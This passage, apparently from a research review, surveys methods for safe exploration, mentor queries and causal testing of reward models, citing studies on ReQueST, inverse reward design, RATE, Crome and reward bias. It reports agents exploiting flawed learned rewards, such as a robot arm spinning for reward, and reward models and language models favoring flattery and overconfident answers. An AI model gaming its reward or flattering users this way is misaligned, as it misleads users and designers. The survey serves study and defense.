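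Most random behavior is uninformative, so the method searches for a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) that maximizes

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J measures how useful the person's answer would be, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the environment model. A higher λ keeps the trajectories more realistic. The method uses four versions of J, which favor:

- trajectories on which the reward models disagree
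- trajectories with a high predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong
- trajectories with a low predicted reward, to get more examples of danger
- trajectories unlike those the person has already labeled

In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started in the opposite corner from the trap, so it rarely went near the trap. In the test it started close to it. When the questions covered only behavior from the training environment, the reward models learned nothing about the trap, and the agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the questions could cover any position on the map. Its reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one, even though training involved no visits to the trap.

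The navigation task needed a low λ, because the useful questions were about positions the agent would not normally reach. In a car-racing game, the most realistic setting of λ worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may find unrealistic images hard to judge. So the questions that best separate a cause from its correlate may be the ones that people answer least reliably. These experiments couldn't test this because they replaced people with programs that knew the true reward. The environment model also learned from random actions, some of which would be dangerous in a real environment.

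*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. The task was to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying to stay safe, and the environment model learned from their recordings. Collecting feedback on made-up video clips took another ten hours. People gave this feedback by drawing a curve to show how good each moment of a clip was.

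The resulting agent usually collected two apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it had to fall off the edge more than 900 times to learn not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes. Removing every recording that contained a fall from the environment model's training data made no significant difference to the final agent's safety, probably because people gave low ratings to getting close to the edge.

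Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no warning stage for people to rate. The method also needs people who can explore the environment safely and recognize harm when they see it. Collecting a few hours of such exploration would be much harder with a helicopter than on a virtual platform.

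A learned simulator is also less useful for finding causes when its training data lacks the combinations an experiment needs. If every recorded car showed its brake lights as it slowed, the model may be unable to simulate a car that slows without them, or may wrongly predict what happens next. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to explore instead of just collecting apples, so that the model would cover the whole environment. Such exploration makes the model more useful for experiments, but people can only explore combinations that the real environment allows.

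### Experimenting within reach of safety

Another option is to let the agent experiment in the real world, but only where it can still return to safe behavior. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. It may be a poor way of doing the task, but it has to be safe. At each step t, the agent may carry out its exploratory action a in state s only if

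cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a) < d

Here d is a safety budget, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later costs. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the total future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the cautious policy. It adds a penalty for each step where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4 so far. Ignoring γ, an action with a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the agent may try it. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 5, which would bring the total to 12, and the cautious policy would take over. As the agent collects data nearby, the penalty falls and more experiments become possible. The agent can also practice riskier behavior in its learned model, where each imagined episode ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in.

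Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies the safety constraint in every episode of training and approaches the best safe policy. In their experiments, the method was safer and more effective than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and it also worked on a real robot.

The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe, an environment that changes smoothly within known limits, and a reset after each episode. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so an accident with a cost of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of happening adds only 5, which could fit within a budget of 10. A designer worried about catastrophes would therefore have to set the budget very low.

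The method is best suited to questions that an agent can approach gradually, such as how closely a car can follow at a given speed. A brake light either works or doesn't, so the agent has no intermediate states from which to learn about broken lights. It could still begin with slow vehicles and large gaps, but the penalty for uncertainty may keep it away from the states that would reveal the cause.

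Knowing the causal graph in advance makes this kind of exploration more efficient. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, looked for safe settings of a 5G mobile network, such as how much computing power to give each part. They define a setting u as safe if

P(the network meets its requirements | do(U = u)) ≥ δ

where δ is the required level of safety. Their method begins by watching the network run and using causal inference to estimate which settings are safe. It then changes the settings itself, choosing interventions that should reduce its uncertainty, and gradually expands the safe region. On a test network, it needed up to ten times less data than current methods that ignore the causal structure.

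Hammar and colleagues built the graph, which had 220 variables and 367 arrows, from their knowledge of the network. Someone trying to find the causes of reward doesn't have such a graph. Hammar and colleagues' method can measure the size of an effect and identify safe settings, but its users must already know which variables affect which. The stakes were also modest, since a network that briefly misses its requirements can usually recover.

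*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) applies a simpler rule to language models that use software tools, for example to change a database. If the records and an assumed causal graph are enough to estimate an action's effect, the system carries out the action only when it is confident that the action won't do harm. If they aren't enough, it experiments, but only when the action uses few resources and can be undone. Otherwise it does nothing.

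In tests on 1,890 simulated cases, the system never carried out a harmful action. Its experiments were also simulated, and the safety guarantee assumes that the causal graph is correct. Each action was also labeled as reversible or irreversible, whereas the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem isn't given that label.

### Asking a mentor

An agent may also be able to ask somebody who already knows what is safe, but this prevents harm only if it asks in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents ask in time in the game CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put it in 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that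 time step.

In five versions, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities suggested it was unsure. All five got the coin more often than the agent did without help, even when they asked very rarely. But they asked mostly at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and hardly ever when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. This makes sense, because an agent that has learned to go right has no reason to be unsure until it reaches the wall.

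Two other versions used an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognize observations that differ from those in training. One applied it to the game's images and the other to the agent's internal representation of them. Both did better than the versions based on action probabilities, though the one that used images did only slightly better. However, asking at random moments worked about as well as the detectors and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because many come early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake.

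To find out why the agent didn't notice the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help. Unlike the earlier versions, these programs trained on the test levels, so they show what is possible and aren't a practical solution. The first received the images and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all.

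This finding adds a difficulty to the argument about unfamiliar states, because an agent may be unable to tell that a state is unfamiliar. A car that has learned to rely on brake lights may pay little attention to the gap. A vehicle slowing with broken lights would then look like ordinary traffic, and the car would neither ask for help nor expect harm. The evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, but the failure is a natural result of training on data in which the agent could ignore the cause.

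Theoretical results on asking for help are more encouraging, but they assume conditions that this agent doesn't meet. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs and can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

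Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state. If the agent is in state x and uses the mentor's advice for state x′, its payoff differs from that of the right advice by at most

L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. This replaces the premise that an agent can't predict harm in unfamiliar states with the weaker claim that its predictions get worse with distance.

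Plaut and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, an agent's regret can approach 1 in the worst case if it asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

Their proof uses many small, unrelated risks. Suppose the state is a random number between 0 and 1, in a range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about exp(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

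The result is better if the safe actions follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set is simple enough for the agent to learn the mentor's policy in a problem without catastrophes. Their algorithm mostly follows what it has learned from the mentor's answers. It asks for help at random moments and whenever the current state is too far from any state in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take.

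They prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a request then approach zero. If n numbers describe each state, the regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million steps, these terms are:

| Numbers describing the state | Term in the regret bound | Term in the bound on requests |
|---|---|---|
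| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

These figures leave out the constants, so they aren't predictions for any real system, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens. With ten numbers, the agent may need help in most of its million steps and still do much worse than the mentor. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theory is useful for a system that relies on camera images only if a much shorter description captures everything that matters for safety.

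The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never gets a reset and can make irreversible errors. Even so, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. This answers the Heaven or Hell problem in principle, because the agent doesn't have to try an action to learn that the mentor avoids it.

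The comparison with the mentor also limits what the agent learns about causes. A car can match a careful driver by keeping its distance, without learning whether the penalty comes from the gap or the lights. To find out, it would need a mentor willing to demonstrate an informative case or able to say which experiments are safe.

The methods in both papers also need a measure of distance between states that reflects dangerous differences. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an anomaly detector could provide one. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, but it did no better than asking for help at random. The program that learned from images on the test levels shows that the necessary information was on the screen. An agent that learned to represent the whole scene, and not only the parts that helped it earn reward in training, might be more likely to notice an important change.

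## Whether the reward being tested is the one the designer intended

Suppose the designer of CoinRun wanted the character to reach the end of the level, and rewarded the coin only because it was always there. An experimenter who moves the coin will correctly find that it causes reward, but that reward is only a proxy for what the designer wanted. An agent trained on the altered levels will then head for a coin in the middle of the level and never reach the end.

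Let S be the reward signal and R* the intended reward. Changing a feature X and recording the signal gives an estimate of P(S | do(X = x)), but the designer needs P(R* | do(X = x)). The two agree only if the signal is right in the states that the intervention creates. A designer who wanted the agent to get the coin and one who wanted it to reach the end of the level could both have written the rule "10 for touching the coin". Every reading of the signal then has the same probability under both intentions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more trials don't help to tell them apart.

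Most of the methods described so far assume that the reward signal is correct. For example, the minimax regret guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that the agent trains on the true reward. Expert queries don't use the reward signal, but they show what causes the expert's actions rather than what causes the reward.

### A designed reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted instead of as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment. Let w be the true weights that the designer puts on each feature, and φ the average amount of each feature in the behavior that the designed reward produces in training. Then

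P(designed reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

where w · φ is the true value of that behavior and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | designed reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contains dirt, grass and the target, but no lava. The amount of lava in the robot's path is zero whatever reward function the designer writes, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the designed reward doesn't change the probability of any weight on lava. An experimenter who adds lava to the map and reads the reward will learn only how the program handles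 lava, not what the designer thinks of it.

The same reasoning applies to correlated features. In another version, two sensors both identify the terrain correctly during training. Their readings are always equal there, so only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behavior, and a reward that uses either sensor works equally well. On the test map, one sensor reads some cells as the target while the other reads them as grass. An experimenter trying to separate a cause from its correlate would create such cells deliberately. But the designer never had to consider them, so the designed reward is the weakest evidence of the designer's intent in the states that are most informative about the signal.

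This isn't true of every intervention. If the designer checked the reward on randomized levels before settling on it, those levels belong to the training environment, and the reward is also evidence about what the designer wants in them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards by treating each as an observation of one true reward. This method reduced the burden on designers and led to better performance. A designer could do the same for a few levels in which the suspect features don't occur together.

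Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot handles its uncertainty cautiously. It samples many possible weights from the distribution above and scores each step using the sampled weights that give it the lowest reward. Robots that did this entered lava less often than robots that treated the designed reward as the true one, even when the input was 50 raw numbers with no separate feature for lava. The method worked less well when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

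The robot's caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs the candidate rewards to include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot received terrain as color values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wanted. They tested the method without human designers and assumed that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to correcting mistaken rewards.

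### When people supply the signal

Asking people to compare outcomes is one way to get evidence that doesn't depend on a written rule. But a reward model trained on their answers can still be wrong in states that the comparisons didn't cover, as with the spoon behind the patient's head. Feeding was one of three main tasks that Tien and colleagues studied. In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints has to touch a target, and in the itch task a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 attempts at each task and trained reward models on every possible pair, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The known true reward provided the labels in place of people. These are the results with the most data:

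| Task | Unseen comparisons ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the bad behavior higher scores than the good behavior, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the gap. In Reacher, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored 3.4. On the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

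The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, turning speed was slightly positively correlated with reward, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The robot spun much faster than in any recording, so even this small weight produced a large reward from the model. Speed and joint angles are *distractor features*, since neither affects the true reward in this task. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the experimenters removed, and removing all of them improved it greatly.

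Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task because the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward. The model used the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance. So even a correct list of the direct causes of reward isn't enough to determine the reward in a new state. An experimenter also has to try enough values of each cause to learn how the reward changes with it.

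The opposite problem occurs when the reward model's input leaves out a cause of the reward. In one comparison, a feeding robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when its reward model had all the relevant information, but in only 4% when information about the food was missing. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that lacked the same information succeeded in 99% of attempts when it trained on the true reward. The information was therefore needed to learn what the person wanted, but not to do the task.

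Accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not reliably predict these failures. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues tried to correct the learned reward by collecting labels on the strange behavior it produced, over 50 rounds. In each round they took ten attempts by the latest policy, labeled comparisons among them and with the earlier recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward model's test error was very low, but the robots still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and different settings might have worked better. The result is still a useful caution, because the labels came from the true reward and so had none of the confusions a person might have. Penalizing the robot for leaving the familiar states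 made performance worse.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* had more success by choosing comparisons carefully. In some of its six gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. The best recorded attempts go straight to the goal and stop, so still water is a good sign that the agent has arrived. A reward model that relies on still water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

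The remedy keeps a ranked list of recorded attempts. At each step, the algorithm picks the attempt whose rank should reveal the most about the reward model's weights. A person compares it with attempts already on the list until its place is clear, and the algorithm infers all the other comparisons from that place. Each answer roughly halves the possible places, so adding an attempt to a list of 30 takes about five questions and yields up to 30 comparisons. But one wrong answer can misplace an attempt and produce many wrong labels. The experiments kept errors rare, and the paper lists sensitivity to them as a limitation.

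With 300 comparisons, the new method's average return on a task with lava was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Its average was higher on all six tasks, though only slightly on two. Ordinary learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent. But the statistical support is weak. In a larger test, the new method failed in 2 of 25 runs and the ordinary one in 6 of 25 (p = 0.08). The new method also only selects among existing recordings, so it needs at least a few in which the agent stopped somewhere other than the goal.

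### Editing text to test a reward model

Reward models are now mainly used to train language models, by scoring their responses to prompts. A reward model can learn to favor features that good responses tend to share, such as length or neat formatting. Experiments are easy with text because anyone can edit a response and score it again.

Changing only one attribute of a response is difficult. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that a single attribute changes, but the model tends to change others too. One test added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the score. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and when the language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers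 the score by 2 points.

Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time. The language model changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected, and the score was again −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the right answer. In general, the estimate is the average of

score(rewrite with the attribute) − score(rewrite without the attribute)

where one of the two is a rewrite of the other. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so its habits affect both scores and cancel on average. The proof makes two assumptions: side effects have the same distribution in both directions, and they add to the score separately from the attribute under test. As the experimenters increased the number of typos, the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero, while a single rewrite and a plain comparison of averages drifted away from it.

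The first assumption is doubtful for some attributes. A rewriter that lengthens an answer may add facts, and one that shortens it may remove them. The second rewrite wouldn't cancel these side effects because they go in opposite directions, so the estimated effect of length would include some of the effect of content.

On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison suggested. One model, designed partly to reduce length bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalize complexity. The tests are also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60. Because they intervene on the reward model's input, they show what its score depends on, but not whether the score should depend on length.

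### Building in the presumed causes of quality

One approach is to decide in advance what makes a response good and train the reward model accordingly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, but nobody has to list the misleading correlates. The model then rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of these attributes. The edit determines the label, so if the rewrite makes the response less accurate, the original is labeled as the better of the two.

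A second kind of training pair teaches the reward model to ignore everything else. Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie". With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that favors the longer text regardless of the question will pay this penalty repeatedly.

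The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, for reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
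| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across six combinations of language model and training format, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. Accuracy improved every time in safety and reasoning but sometimes fell in the chat categories, by as much as 3.3 points. In another test, reward models picked the best of 32 responses to each prompt. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than that of an ordinary reward model in 45% of cases and worse in 22%.

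Srivastava and colleagues also prove, under idealized conditions, that the error depends mainly on the number of true causes and only logarithmically on the number of correlates. One condition is that the causes don't affect the correlates. Length often breaks this condition, because a more thorough answer is usually longer. The tied pairs partly compensate for this, since they include edited answers whose length changed along with their quality.

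Crome's edits build the assumption that accuracy causes quality into the training data rather than testing it, much as a programmer does by recoloring the coin in a recorded frame and keeping the old reward. The assumption is reasonable for accuracy. But the tied pairs could do harm if the language model's list omits something the designer cares about, such as kindness, which a reader can recognize whatever the question was. Labeling a kind answer and a cruel one as tied would teach the reward model that kindness doesn't matter.

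### Whether human judges can fill the gap

A natural way to check is to show people the edited cases and ask which they prefer. Their answers provide evidence that is missing from the reward signal, because people who care about different things will answer differently. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used the double-rewrite method to make responses longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view.

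Four reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on new pairs in which the worse response also had the unwanted feature, and average disagreement fell to 32.5%. It dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery.

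The main objection is that the judges may make the same mistakes as the reward models, which were trained on people's choices between responses. In a sample of 2,500 of those comparisons, people chose the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

Editing one feature at a time seems to remove some of this confusion. People's preference for jargon was weaker in the edited pairs than in the original data, perhaps because it was easier to notice when little else differed. But their preference for lists was stronger. This suggests that many people simply like lists, in which case formatting is one cause of their preferences and a reward model should respond to it.

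Flattery is a harder case. In the edited pairs, people chose the more flattering response about half the time. The reward models already favored flattery less than people did, and the extra training made them favor it even less, so they disagreed with people more. This was a failure by the study's measure, but a designer who doesn't want a flattering assistant would call it an improvement. More judgments of the same kind can't settle this, because it depends on whether the designer wants the reward to reflect the judges' reactions or something else.

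Using several judges doesn't solve the problem of shared confusion. If three judges each make a mistake 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If the same confusion causes all the judges' mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. Language models may be worse judges in this respect. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses language models to evaluate its results and acknowledges that these judges may share the biases of the models they evaluate.

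Human judgment is still useful despite this objection. Anyone shown a spoon behind a patient's head can see that something has gone wrong, and few people would need training to prefer a clear sentence to one full of needless jargon. But human judgment is much weaker evidence when the correlate appeals to the judge directly, as flattery does, or when the judge can't observe the true cause. For example, someone who doesn't know the answer to a question may be able to judge a response only by how confident it sounds.

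### Features missing from the list

An experimenter can edit only the features someone has thought of, and correcting the reward for one feature can make the model worse on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long responses. With the strongest penalty, the average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A likely explanation is that expressing doubt makes a response longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model also tends to score confident answers highly.

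They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this problem, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The proof keeps the test data, the reward model, the correction and the true reward the same, and changes only the language model that will train on the corrected reward. The correction works for one language model, but for others it shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward. The test results are the same in every case because they don't depend on which responses the language model will learn to produce. RewardBench is a test of this kind, so Crome's gains on it are limited evidence about how a language model trained with Crome would behave.

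The solution is to test the reward on the responses it leads to. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model with at least two language models, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published projects they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it. Their test needs a list of features to measure, and a bias could move to a feature that isn't on the list.

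*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find such features automatically by testing how edits change a reward model's preferences. Many other methods, such as *BiasReducer* (2026), start from a fixed list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* identified six ways a language model might exploit the reward models. Training three reward models on edited examples of these weaknesses improved their results on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy.

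A search of this kind can find unexpected features that raise the score, but not causes of the intended reward that the score leaves out, because editing those doesn't change the score. In the feeding task, no experiment on a reward model without access to the food could have shown that the food mattered, but a person watching the robot would have seen the food spill.
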